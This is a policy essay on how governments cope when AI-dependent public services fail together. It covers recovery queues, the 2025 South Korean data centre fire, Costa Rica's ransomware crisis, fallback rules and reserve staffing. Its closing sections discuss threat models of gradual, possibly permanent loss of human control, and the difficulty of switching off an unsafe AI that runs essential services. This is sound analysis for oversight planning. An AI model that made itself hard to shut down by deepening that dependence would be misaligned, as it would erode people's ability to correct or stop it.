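Managers mostly prepare for failures one service at a time, and can easily promise the same people to several services. The invented city might keep a register of 40 people who can answer telephones, drive and type when a department is in trouble. The dispatch department plans to borrow 15 of them, payroll 20, the water utility 18 and the benefits office 22. An auditor who checks any one of these plans will find enough people on the register, but together the plans need 75. If ten of the 40 already work in the four departments, the city has only 30 people to fill those 75 places. Nobody notices the shortage as long as the plans give only numbers, but listing the reserves by name would expose it in an afternoon.

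Contractors can promise the same engineers to several customers. A repair firm with 12 engineers might promise each of its 30 customers that four will arrive within a day, but it can serve only three customers at once on those terms. This need not be dishonest, since insurers also hold less money than they would need if every customer claimed at once. The arrangement works while the customers' failures are independent, but they may not be if all 30 use the same AI model.

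For a single customer, such contracts can work very well. Meny (2025), in *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, describes how the state recovered from a ransomware attack that August. Nevada already had agreements with outside specialists, including the security firm Mandiant and a Microsoft response team, and called them in within hours. It committed $1.3 million to these firms, and 50 of its own employees worked 4,212 hours of overtime, or about three extra hours a day each for four weeks. The state paid its employees on schedule and restored all the affected services within 28 days. The governor's office is describing its own success, but the figures are specific. Nobody knows how long the same firms would have taken if thirty states had called them that week.

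Officials can also run short of time. Suppose the finance minister has to approve emergency purchases, and each of the thirty services sends three requests that take an hour each to consider. The minister needs 90 hours, more than a week of 12-hour days. Letting department heads approve smaller purchases would remove most of this delay, provided somebody has signed the permission before the emergency.

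### Repair tools that need repairing

Sometimes engineers can't start repairs because the failure has also disabled the tools they need. For example, an engineer may have to log in through the same login system that needs repair. When Facebook's network dropped off the internet in October 2021, its engineers also lost many of the internal tools they would normally have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to its data centres.

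In the thirty-service model, the specialists might share a tool that shows which servers each service uses. Without it, each repair takes three days instead of two. Restoring the tool takes all ten specialists four days. If they repair the services without it, four are back within 14 days and the last returns on day 90. If they restore the tool first, five are back within that time and the last returns on day 64. Restoring the tool first is clearly better, but no service returns until day 6, and a minister may be reluctant to defend that delay in public.

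The invented city could easily build such a loop into its AI systems. If its engineers diagnose faults with an assistant based on the same developer's model as dispatch and payroll, a failure of that model would disable the assistant along with the services they need to restore. They can avoid this with precautions such as a printed list of systems and an emergency account that doesn't depend on the normal login, though somebody has to keep the list current.

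### The South Korean data centre fire

The fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 is a well-documented case of a state having to restore many services at once. It started when a lithium-ion battery caught fire as workers were moving batteries out of a server room, and AI did not cause it. The Korea Herald's *Fire at S. Korea's central data hub exposes major gaps* reported that the fire destroyed 96 systems and that staff switched off another 551 to protect them from the heat.

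The Interior Ministry published running counts of the recovery. The Yonhap news agency reported them in a story carried in Sakshi Post's *South Korea*. A series of articles also reported them, including The Asia Business Daily's *96 Systems Completely Destroyed, Four Weeks Expected for Relocation and Setup*, *Government Computer System Recovery Rate Reaches 40%*, *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%* and *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored*.

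| Date in 2025 | Days since the fire | All systems restored | Top-priority systems restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 62 of 647 (10%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| 6 October | 10 | 157 of 647 (24%) | No figure |
| 13 October | 17 | 284 of 709 (40%) | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| 24 October | 28 | 481 of 709 (68%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| 31 October | 35 | 631 of 709 (89%) | 40 of 40 |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 of 709 | 40 of 40 |

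Putting important systems first clearly worked in the first few days, but it worked less well later. Between 13 and 24 October, the government restored only three more top-priority systems but 194 others. By the time the last top-priority system returned, 87 per cent of those in the lowest grade were back too. Giving a system priority doesn't help if its server room has no power or somebody has to rebuild its data by hand.

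State auditors were more critical and found that officials did not properly follow the order of priority, according to Kim Su-jin's *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, a Korean news report. The auditors counted 58 systems that needed the fastest recovery, of which 12 took three weeks or more and 10 took four weeks or more. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and just seven of those helped in the recovery. Of 690 backup facilities, 237 were in the same server room as the original, and some systems lost both.

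The official estimates of recovery time grew almost at once. On the Sunday after the fire, the government expected to need about two weeks. The Asia Business Daily's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems* reported an estimate of two to three weeks for the destroyed systems on Monday morning, and by that afternoon the estimate was four weeks. On Tuesday, Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea* gave "at least four weeks" for the full recovery. It took 95 days, nearly seven times the first estimate. The forecasts made on 31 October were much more accurate. Officials promised to finish the systems staying in Daejeon by the third week of November and those moving to a centre in Daegu by the end of the year, and they met both dates.

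One reason for the poor early estimates may be that officials didn't know how many systems they had lost. The list was in N-TOPS, the data centre's internal management system, which had also gone down. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*, the government could correct the total from 647 to 709 only after engineers restored N-TOPS. It made the correction on 9 October, nearly two weeks after the fire. Until then, the recovery plan had left out 62 systems, or at least the recovery percentages had been too high. An offline copy of the list in another building would have prevented this.

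The recovery depended on physical work that had to be done in order, so it did not much resemble ten specialists working through a line of identical jobs. Extra programmers would not have sped up this work. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, gives the sequence. Engineers had to get the cooling working before they could start any systems, and they started the first ones two days after the fire. Cleaners finished removing dust from one fifth-floor server room on 5 October, and the room had power again on 11 October. Many systems elsewhere in the building were connected to the fifth floor, so undamaged machines had to wait as well.

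The money came later still, when the cabinet approved 152 billion won for the recovery on 21 October, 25 days after the fire, mostly to buy equipment. About two-thirds of the systems were back within three days of that decision, so the wait for funds can only have delayed the rest. A second sum, which included the cost of moving systems to Daegu, followed on 11 November. Wages for the recovery workers made up about 7 per cent of the two sums together. Such workers could still have been scarce, because someone who understands a 15-year-old government database may be very hard to find and yet earn an ordinary wage.

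Skilled staff seem to have been hard to find. A former head of the data centre service told the committee that the service had about 300 officials, relied on about 1,000 contractors and struggled to recruit good people at government pay. The committee's task force heard that the service was short of specialists who understood how all the systems fitted together. The work also wore people out. Before a meeting on 9 October, the interior minister and others stood in silence for a ministry employee who had died while responding to the outage. The minister said it had become very important to relieve the fatigue of the people on site.

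### What Korean offices did in the meantime

Most offices found some way to continue. Emergency calls to 119 still worked by voice, but not by video or text, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korean PM apologises after data centre fire halts govt services* (2025). The Korea Times' *public services set for massive delays amid outage* (2025) reported that people had to file complaints at a local community centre, and that bereaved families had to contact crematoriums one by one because the national booking site was down. The government accepted petitions and veterans' claims in person or by post. It also extended tax deadlines and waived fees for documents issued over the counter, so fewer people lost money by waiting.

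Officials also drafted documents by hand until their main document system returned in early October. Sakshi Post reported that industry ministry staff had to approve flights and hotels in writing for the delegation negotiating tariffs with the United States. Officials used private messaging apps while their email was down, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

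Disease reporting is the best example of a fallback that lasted. Hospitals and clinics normally report infections through a national system, which was down until 28 October. The disease control agency took reports of the most dangerous infections by telephone and, within a day, set up online forms for less urgent ones. For the diseases the agency later compared, the forms had recorded 3,913 cases over the month, about one in twenty fewer than the 4,098 in the official system after health centres entered the missing records. The forms kept working partly because they were run by Naver and Google, whose services the fire hadn't affected.

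The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reported that auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, including social costs. The data centre had estimated 59.7 billion. An agency that counts only its burnt equipment will see little reason to pay for a better fallback, because most of the loss falls on other people.

### Costa Rica, 2022

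Costa Rica had fewer resources and a harder time. In April 2022, a criminal group called Conti attacked the finance ministry with ransomware, and attacks soon affected nearly thirty public bodies. The affected systems were again ordinary software. The ministry took its tax and customs systems offline, and customs officers had to clear goods with paper forms and email while containers piled up. The customs system stayed offline until June, about two months after the attack.

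The attack also disrupted public pay. Thousands of teachers received the wrong amount or nothing, and some protested in the streets. The government could still send money to banks, but it had lost much of the information about who should get how much, as happened in the Kronos outage.

Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. This let the government spend money and sign contracts with fewer of the usual procedures. The declaration came three weeks after the first attack, partly because of the change of government. South Korea's cabinet took about as long to approve its first recovery money. In both countries, engineers began work well before the exceptional powers or funds arrived.

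On 31 May, a second group's ransomware hit Costa Rica's social security fund, which runs the country's public hospitals. The fund shut down its digital health records. Hospitals used paper and postponed tens of thousands of appointments. The finance ministry still hadn't restored its customs system, so the country had two large repairs under way at once. The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft helped, and the US government later gave $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's defences.

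Costa Rica probably could not have recovered as quickly without foreign help. It is hard to know how much that help shortened the outage, because nobody has published a day-by-day account of what each group did. Some of the help was meant to prevent future attacks and would not have restored customs any sooner.

### When the helpers are hit too

Foreign engineers could help Costa Rica because their own governments' systems were working. Mutual aid, in which neighbours agree to lend each other staff and equipment, also depends on the lender's systems working. It works well after storms, when power companies in places the storm missed send repair crews to places it hit.

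Neighbouring cities that share an AI supplier may all lose services at the same time. Three cities, each with ten specialists, might agree that if one of them is in trouble, the other two will each lend it five. If only one city loses thirty services, it then has 20 specialists and can restore 14 services within 14 days, instead of the seven it could restore with its own staff. If all three cities lose thirty services each, none can spare anyone, and each restores only seven in that time, though its emergency plan may still list 20 specialists.

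Helpers can also leave before every service is restored. If the ten specialists in the original model restore five services by day 10 and half of them then return to their own employers to handle emergencies, the last service comes back on day 110 instead of day 60.

South Korea was fortunate in this respect. The fire was confined to one building, so the centres in Daegu and Gwangju kept working, and Daegu could take over 16 of the damaged systems. A faulty update to software used at all three centres would have left nowhere to move those systems.

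Larger states recover faster from a partial failure. A state with 300 services and 100 specialists can restore 30 services in six days, while the small state needs 60 days. But if all 300 fail, the large state also needs 60 days. Its size doesn't help when the failure grows in proportion, which is another reason to care how many services share a supplier.

A public service's ability to recover may depend less on wealth than on stability. In *Managing the AI Future*, Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026) argues that rich organisations can hire engineers and build backups, while public institutions under stress often can't recover in the same way. Her example is the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, where a digital payroll programme serves more than 800,000 people and where 809 drones and missiles struck in about three months of 2026. She imagines adding AI to that payroll and asks whether officials could still pause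 or override the AI after an attack had cut the network. The region isn't poor, but its engineers may have to repair power lines, networks and payroll in the same week. Her argument seems right, though she offers no data on recovery times. Places like this may have one advantage, since people who are used to power cuts are more likely to keep paper forms.

### Ways to shorten the queue

A state can reduce the harm without adding staff by using triage, the sorting of cases by urgency, as the different repair orders showed. Triage can also apply within a service. For example, the specialists might restore only the part of payroll that sends out basic wages, leaving overtime and expenses until later. If restoring basic functions takes 5 specialist-days per service instead of 20, ten specialists can do this for two services a day, reaching 28 of the thirty services within 14 days and the last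 two on day 15.

Partial restoration may be the cheapest improvement available, though not every service divides easily and a partly restored system can be awkward to run. Officials can prepare by deciding in advance which functions to restore first. They also need to agree on priorities across departments, because the list won't help if every department gives its own system top priority.

AI might also make the repairs faster. An assistant could search fault logs, write scripts to reinstall software or compare thousands of payroll records from before and after an outage. If it saved half the specialists' time, the effect in the model would be the same as doubling their number, and 14 services would be back in time instead of seven. Savings of this size are plausible for software work, particularly when the thirty systems have similar faults.

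They are less plausible for the rest of the work. Nobody in Daejeon could have used a language model to clear dust from a server or get a cabinet decision sooner. People also have to check the repairs, because a hurried fix can cause another outage. The city's engineers can use AI only if they still have access to it. An assistant that runs on a different developer's model, or on a computer in the engineers' own office, would be far more useful than a slightly better one that failed along with dispatch.

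### Stretched or exhausted

Judging by the governor's report, Nevada used far less help than was available. It faced only one attack, and outside firms had time to respond.

South Korea's capacity was stretched, and for some services it may have run out. Whether it did depends on what counts as acceptable. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports that the government has since set a one-hour target for restoring its core systems. By that standard, the recovery was far too slow. But disease reporting shows that a system can be down for a month without its service collapsing. Four days after the fire, the vice interior minister said that inspections of local offices had found inconvenience but not much confusion, though he admitted that problems remained with property transactions and social security. He had an interest in sounding calm, but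 the public could visit the offices he was describing.

Of the three cases, Costa Rica came closest to exhaustion. Its own specialists needed foreign help, customs ran badly for two months, and some teachers went without pay. Even so, goods kept crossing the border and the government eventually restored its systems. In none of the three cases was a state permanently unable to restore its services, and none involved AI that had replaced most of a service's staff. In South Korea, the clerks who accepted petitions at a counter were already employed there. A country that had let them go would have faced the same 95 days of repairs with far fewer people to keep services running.

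Determining exactly where exhaustion began would require knowing the day each office's manual work became unacceptable. The published Korean counts give the day each batch of computers came back, but no comparable dates for the counters, telephones and paper forms. An office could keep that record during an outage by writing down each evening how many people were still waiting and the longest wait among them.

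## What governments do to keep a human fallback

Counters kept some South Korean services going after the 2025 fire, though they were probably not intended as a backup for the computers. Some governments now prepare more deliberately for computer failures. Most of their plans concern hackers or fires, but some would also help a service that had lost its AI.

### Running while cut off

The most demanding programme is CI Fortify, which asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to keep running without outside connections. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, launched it in October 2025, and CISA followed with an American version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict they can't rely on telecoms, the internet or vendors, and that attackers will have some access to the systems that control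 their equipment. The Australian agency wants operators to be able to run in isolation for three months, while CISA's target is "weeks to months".

*CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sets out CISA's steps for operators. An operator first decides which customers can't go without its service, such as military bases, and how much they need. It then lists the equipment required to supply them and plans how to run it without vendor support, remote monitoring or cloud software. In case attackers damage the equipment anyway, staff keep backups and practise replacing parts and switching to manual operation. They also look for repairs that need an outside connection, for example because software must contact a licensing server.

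A power company can prioritize customers by cutting off one district to supply another, but CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that water systems aren't designed to work that way. *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026), from the water sector's information-sharing body, WaterISAC, says utilities need to keep treating and distributing water while disconnected.

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners published a more detailed guide. It describes an imaginary electricity company that disconnects in stages, starting with remote workers' access and ending with complete isolation. The company decides beforehand what will trigger each stage. The guide recommends testing all vital systems, since testing only some may miss a dependency. It also warns that in a crisis operators will compete for a common pool of vendors, fuel and incident responders.

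Neither the October guidance nor CISA's steps, as Crowell & Moring list them, mention AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, the notice announcing the July guide, says that advanced AI makes attackers more capable. Isolation would still cut off any AI that runs in a vendor's data centre, so a utility that can manage three months of isolation can also manage three months without that AI. AI that runs on the utility's own computers will keep working, so the utility could complete the exercise without learning whether its staff can do without it.

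In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with agencies from several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. It tells operators to make sure that any process using AI can return to manual control or older automation, to list every AI component and whatever relies on it, and to ask vendors for the ability to switch AI features off. Its main remedy for lost skills is training, which doesn't help a utility that employs too few people to train.

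A three-month fallback depends heavily on having enough staff. Suppose the invented city's water utility needs six extra operators on duty around the clock to drive between pumping stations. It would need about 25 people working 40 hours a week for 13 weeks. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that staffing levels may make complete isolation difficult at first.

CI Fortify is voluntary in both countries, and money for it is scarce. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure*, a trade article produced with AI assistance, describes federal grants as limited compared with the investment required. It cites a $2.5 million New York programme to help smaller water utilities improve cyber security. Divided among 50 utilities, this would be $50,000 each, probably less than one operator costs for a year. Richard Forno of the University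 of Maryland, Baltimore County, expects many companies to refuse to pay for the equipment and staff they would have to keep on standby.

CISA's budget also fell from almost $2.9 billion to just under $2.4 billion in a year, according to figures that a security company's chief executive gave in IT Brew's *A cybersecurity leader wants more from CISA* (2026). Its regional offices, which are supposed to help assess operators' plans, have lost staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, although CISA has permission to hire 329 people. The first few assessments had begun as a pilot by May. They may find weak plans, but hardly any utility will disconnect for three months to test its plan. A weekend test would be more practical, and managers could use it to estimate how many people a longer disconnection would require.

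### A second copy of the system

South Korea's government plans to run its 76 top-grade systems from two data centres to meet its one-hour recovery target, Korea JoongAng Daily reported in October 2026. Thirteen core systems, including resident registration, have priority for backups by mid-2027. By then, a centre in Gongju should also be copying 121 of the Daejeon centre's systems in real time. The ministry gave no price in that report. Running a system in two places could nearly double its hardware and hosting costs, so it makes sense to start with a few of the country's roughly 15,000 public systems.

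A duplicate site helps after a fire at one site, but not after a faulty update that engineers install at both. Copying data in real time can also spread errors. If a payroll AI in Daejeon records the wrong allowance for 4,000 nurses, the copy in Gongju will have the same wrong allowance seconds later. Engineers can reduce these risks by updating one site a few days after the other and keeping older copies of the data. These precautions won't correct a mistake that the AI model has made since it was installed, because there is no earlier, correct version. Using a different model at the second site would help only with errors that the two models don't share.

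Suppose a system has four serious failures in ten years, one caused by damage to a building and three by software. A perfect duplicate in another building would prevent only the failure caused by building damage. Even that requires practice, since most of South Korea's earlier disaster recovery systems didn't help after the fire. Officials could test the new ones by running the service from the second site for a day every few months.

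### Does a right to stop the AI require enough staff?

The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter duties on AI uses that it classes as high-risk. The list on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes evaluating emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters and ambulances, and triaging emergency patients. AI used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of draft EU guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a narrow gateway.

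The EU AI Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure may be too narrow to cover the AI that utilities depend on most. DATUREX's *Recital 55* reproduces the Act's reason for the category, which is that a failure could endanger many people's lives and health. The recital then describes safety components as systems that protect people or infrastructure but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Read literally, this would exclude pump-control AI with no other controller behind it. The Act's general definition is wider and includes components whose failure endangers people, so a court might still count such a system as a safety component. An AI that calculates wages under existing pay rules probably isn't high-risk.

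Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission), the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it with a button or similar procedure so that it halts "in a safe state". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they must also understand the system's limits and remain aware that people tend to trust AI too much.

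The dispatch centre in the earlier example has 12 people on duty and needs 20 to work from paper cards. Suppose one of the 12 is trained to oversee the AI and has the authority to stop it. The centre appears to comply with Article 14, but if she stops the AI, it will be eight people short. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the rule that organisations using high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but remain free to organise their own resources. These articles therefore don't appear to require organisations to keep enough people to run the service without the AI.

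A lawyer could argue that a dispatch system hasn't halted in a safe state if nobody can answer the calls. Article 26 also leaves other legal duties in force, and EU telecoms law requires member states to ensure that calls to the emergency number 112 are properly answered and handled. That requirement might force a government to hire more dispatchers after a bad outage, but it doesn't set a staffing level in advance.

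Nobody can yet judge how well the oversight duties work. RAYVN, a vendor, says the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as dispatch. At the staff turnover assumed earlier, a centre would lose about eight of its 40 paper-trained dispatchers in those extra 16 months.

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 comes closer to requiring a fallback. The Austrian regulator RTR presents it as overlapping with the AI Act. The AI Act regulates the AI system, while the Directive aims to keep the essential service running, whatever technology it uses. Organisations that a member state identifies as critical must assess their risks, including their dependence on other sectors, and take measures to recover from incidents. They must consider business continuity and alternative supply chains, and train their staff.

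To assess these risks properly, a water company would almost certainly have to consider what it would do if its AI stopped. But the Directive doesn't require the fallback to be human, and it leaves cyber security to another law. Its public administration category covers only central government, so it would not cover a city's payroll office. Member states had until July 2026 to identify their critical organisations, so it is too early to tell whether the duties have changed anything.

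Some laws require human operators. American regulations require a nuclear plant with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift. These operators must pass an operating test every year. Keeping four people on duty around the clock takes about 17 full-time posts, which the plant must fill however good its automation is. Dispatch centres could have a similar rule, but it would do more harm than good if it forced centres with too few applicants to close.

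### Practice, people and suppliers

Grid operators have some of the best-established drills. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII, a North American exercise. Such exercises simulate an emergency, so they test decisions and communication better than endurance. Standards set by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, require major control centres to test their backup arrangements every year for at least two continuous hours. This requirement is binding, unlike CI Fortify, but the minimum test is much shorter than three months.

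A dispatch centre that needs eight extra people to work from cards could hold a four-hour drill each month for roughly $17,000 a year. That covers 384 extra staff hours, about a fifth of a full-time job, at $45 an hour. With 20 people in each drill, all 51 of the centre's dispatchers would practise four or five times a year. Keeping the eight extra people on every shift would take about 34 posts and cost $2.7 million a year at $80,000 a post. Drills maintain skills but don't provide enough people for a three-week outage.

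Reserve lists can supply some of the staff needed when AI fails. American emergency centres already lend one another dispatchers through Telecommunicator Emergency Response Taskforces, which sent people to North Carolina after Hurricane Helene in 2024. The visiting dispatchers knew how to handle emergency calls but had to learn local procedures. This arrangement costs little between disasters and has worked during them. It would be much less useful if the lending centres had lost the same AI, or if their dispatchers had never worked without one.

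Governments can also limit how many services share a supplier. In the earlier example, ten specialists took two days to restore each of 30 services, and 23 came back too late. If no AI developer could supply more than ten of the 30, one developer's sudden withdrawal would make at most three services late. With a limit of seven, none would be late. The limit also has to account for the suppliers' own suppliers.

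NASA paid for this kind of protection in 2014, when it hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, under contracts worth up to $4.2 billion and $2.6 billion. When Boeing's spacecraft had thruster problems on its first crewed flight in 2024, NASA decided to bring the two astronauts home with SpaceX. A second AI supplier would cost a city far less than a second spacecraft cost NASA, but some departments might have to use a worse model.

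Enforcing such a limit requires a register of which services use which suppliers. In Europe, the Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and insurers to keep a record of their technology contracts and give it to regulators. In November 2025, regulators used these records to name 19 providers as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they now oversee all 19 directly. A government could require public services to keep similar records of their AI suppliers. If 500 critical services each took two working days to trace their suppliers, the first version of the register would take about four and a half person-years of work. Officials would have to restrict access to it because an attacker could use it to choose targets.

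Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* proposes that the US president designate AI itself as critical infrastructure. A lead agency would coordinate security standards and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage, and AI companies would have to report serious incidents. The advocacy group argues that a fault in one widely used model could spread to everything built on it. In 2024 the White House declined to create a separate critical infrastructure sector for space, partly because space systems were already part of many other sectors. The same objection could apply to AI, but the group replies that space systems already had regulators, while nobody has comparable authority over AI.

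The designation might make it easier to find shared suppliers and prevent attacks on them. But the group's recommendations concern the security of AI, and wouldn't add dispatchers who can work from cards. They could even increase dependence on AI if departments relied on the new protection and stopped maintaining their own fallbacks.

| Measure | Which part of the problem it reduces | Main cost | How far it has been tested |
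|---|---|---|---|
| CI Fortify | Dependence on outside suppliers | Separate equipment and extra staff | First pilot assessments |
| South Korea's duplicate systems | Joint failure when one site is lost | A second set of systems | Still being built |
| AI Act oversight | Errors that an overseer notices | Training and changes to design | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Drills | Loss of skill, which causes lock-in | A few hundred staff hours a year per centre | Every year at grid control centres, briefly |
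| Retained posts | Dependence and short endurance | Wages | Long in use at nuclear plants |
| Reserve lists | Shortage of people in the common pool | Little until somebody needs them | In hurricanes |
| Limits on suppliers | Correlated failure | Higher prices or a worse product | In human spaceflight |
| Register of dependencies | Correlated failure that nobody has noticed | Staff time and the risk of a leak | In European finance |
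| Designating AI as critical infrastructure | Attacks on shared suppliers | A lead agency and new standards | Only a proposal |

### When a reserve is worth its cost

Money spent on a fallback cannot be spent on the service itself. The 34 people in the retained posts could instead crew four more ambulances day and night, which might save lives every week. A reserve is easier to justify if it does useful work in normal times. Its members could, for example, answer the non-emergency line and move to emergency calls when the AI stops.

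Working by hand may also be less safe than using the AI. Suppose a centre receives 60 real emergency calls a day, and dispatchers miss 2 per cent of them by hand but 1 per cent with AI. Delaying the AI for six months to build a perfect fallback would then mean about 110 more missed emergencies, so the centre would do better to adopt the AI now and build the fallback alongside it. Practising by hand on live calls for 48 hours a year would add about one missed emergency a year. If this practice reduced the share missed in a three-week outage from 10 to 4 per cent, it would prevent about 76. On these figures, live drills are worthwhile if such an outage happens more than about once in 60 years. Practising on recorded calls would avoid the harm altogether, but it may prepare dispatchers less well.

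A department can compare the yearly cost of the whole reserve with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the yearly chance of needing it. Suppose a dispatch reserve costs $300,000 a year and the chance of a long outage is 4 per cent a year. The reserve would prevent $4 million of harm if neighbouring centres were still working and could send dispatchers, but $20 million if they had failed too.

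The reserve is worth $160,000 a year if the centre always fails alone, and $480,000 if half of the long outages also affect its neighbours. It pays for itself once more than about 22 per cent of long outages affect the neighbours too. Below that share, the manager should spend the money on something else. The centre's own record doesn't show this share, so a manager who looks only at that record may calculate the chance of an outage correctly and still make the wrong decision.

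The yearly cost is the easiest of these figures to find. No AI dispatch system has run long enough to show how often it will fail for weeks, and the case for the reserve depends heavily on that chance. At 1 per cent, the reserve isn't worth its cost even if every outage is joint, while at 10 per cent it is worth its cost even if none are. A register of shared suppliers would help estimate how many outages would be joint. The harm prevented depends on how well people would cope with and without the reserve, which a centre can start to measure by running a drill.

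## Whether dependence could make the loss of human control permanent

A city keeps reserve dispatchers to work until its AI is restored or replaced. Some writers on AI risk fear an outcome that no reserve would help with, in which people permanently lose control of their institutions, possibly while every service keeps running.

### What permanence adds to the argument

Suppose a state has too few engineers to restore thirty services in time, as in the earlier example. A year later, some people may still be waiting for their pensions. But the state can train more engineers, borrow some from abroad or build a cruder system that works. The loss is permanent only if something keeps blocking all of these routes.

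Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. South Korea has less than 1 per cent of the world's people, so the data centre fire there was far from catastrophic by this definition.

Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to get it back. A city council that can't change its payroll rules this year has little influence over payroll, but it has a good chance of regaining that influence if its payroll contract ends in two years and its clerks still know the rules.

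Permanent loss could follow a catastrophe or come without one. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total probability as

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is a permanent loss of any kind, including extinction and irreversible collapse. C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused partly by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent loss after such a catastrophe. The paper gives no estimates. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent, Q were 95 per cent and the last term, the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe, were 1 per cent, the total risk would be 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 per cent. Two-thirds of that risk would come from gradual loss without a catastrophe, which spare radios and duplicate data centres would do little to prevent.

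Services fail together when the AI stops, whereas people gradually lose control when it works so well that nobody wants to return to human operation. Frequent outages would keep staff in practice, as the simulation of skill loss suggested, and would remind councils why they employ people. A long run of good service should therefore not reassure a city that people will keep control.

### The case for permanence

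In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and perhaps even more because these institutions have always needed people's work. A government needs workers to tax, clerks to run its offices, and soldiers and police who will follow orders. Even a dictator therefore has some reason to educate people and avoid driving them to revolt.

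Their best real-world evidence is the *rentier state*, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Because it depends less on taxing its citizens, it can become less answerable to them. Norway is a counterexample, since it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, so the order of events may matter.

AI could also reduce the state's need for people within public services. If officials in the invented city wanted dispatch to ignore calls from one district, they would need a dozen dispatchers to cooperate, and one would probably refuse or tell a journalist. With an AI, they might only need to change a setting. The supplier could object, as Anthropic did to the Pentagon, but the check on the government would then be a company's policy rather than the government's own staff.

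Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence over the economy, culture or the state to weaken their influence over the other two. If AI did most paid work, for example, a government could tax the profits and pay everybody an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Trying to protect people from manipulative AI content could also give the state power over what they read. The researchers conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because each institution that might correct the others would be losing its reasons to serve people.

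*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a shorter route to permanent loss of control. In its account, companies that let AI make decisions outpace those that don't, and the faster pace then requires still more AI, which the paper calls "self-reinforcing dependence". Eventually, essential infrastructure can't be separated from AI without risking collapse, and people no longer have the skills to take over. The paper calls this "irreversible entanglement". It sketches the process in a few paragraphs and doesn't measure it.

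| Step in the argument | Whose | How far it concerns public services |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their work | Kulveit and colleagues | Directly, for officials, nurses and police |
| AI replaces that work | Kulveit and colleagues | Partly, since most taxpayers work elsewhere |
| AI pursues harmful incentives more effectively | Kulveit and colleagues | Where a service has a bad target, such as closing cases quickly |
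| The economy, culture and the state weaken one another | Kulveit and colleagues | Mostly through benefits and other public payments |
| Those who refuse AI fall behind | Hendrycks and colleagues | Weakly, because a dispatch centre has no competitors |
| AI-run work needs more AI to keep pace | Hendrycks and colleagues | Where AI increases the number of calls or claims |
| People lose skills, and stopping becomes too costly | Hendrycks and colleagues | Directly |
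| Armed forces can't give up AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | In defence |

Dispatch, payroll and water services could all come to depend on AI without meeting all the conditions in either argument for permanent loss of control. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires AI to replace human work across most of the economy. The one by Hendrycks and colleagues relies on competition, which is weak in most public services, although staff shortages and tight budgets may push them in the same direction. Dependence in public services alone could complete only one step towards permanent loss of control, by making the AI too disruptive to stop.

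### The switch-off problem

A government may suspect that an AI is unsafe, have the legal power and technical means to stop it, and still leave it running because stopping it would cause immediate deaths.

In a hypothetical country, one model runs several public services. The government's advisers think there is a 2 per cent chance that the model will cause a disaster in the next year that kills 5,000 people, so leaving it on leads to 100 deaths on average. Stopping it removes the risk, but 15 people die in each service while staff learn to manage without it. If the model runs six services, stopping it leads to 90 deaths, and the government should stop it. If it runs seven, stopping it leads to 105 deaths, so the same government with the same evidence leaves it on.

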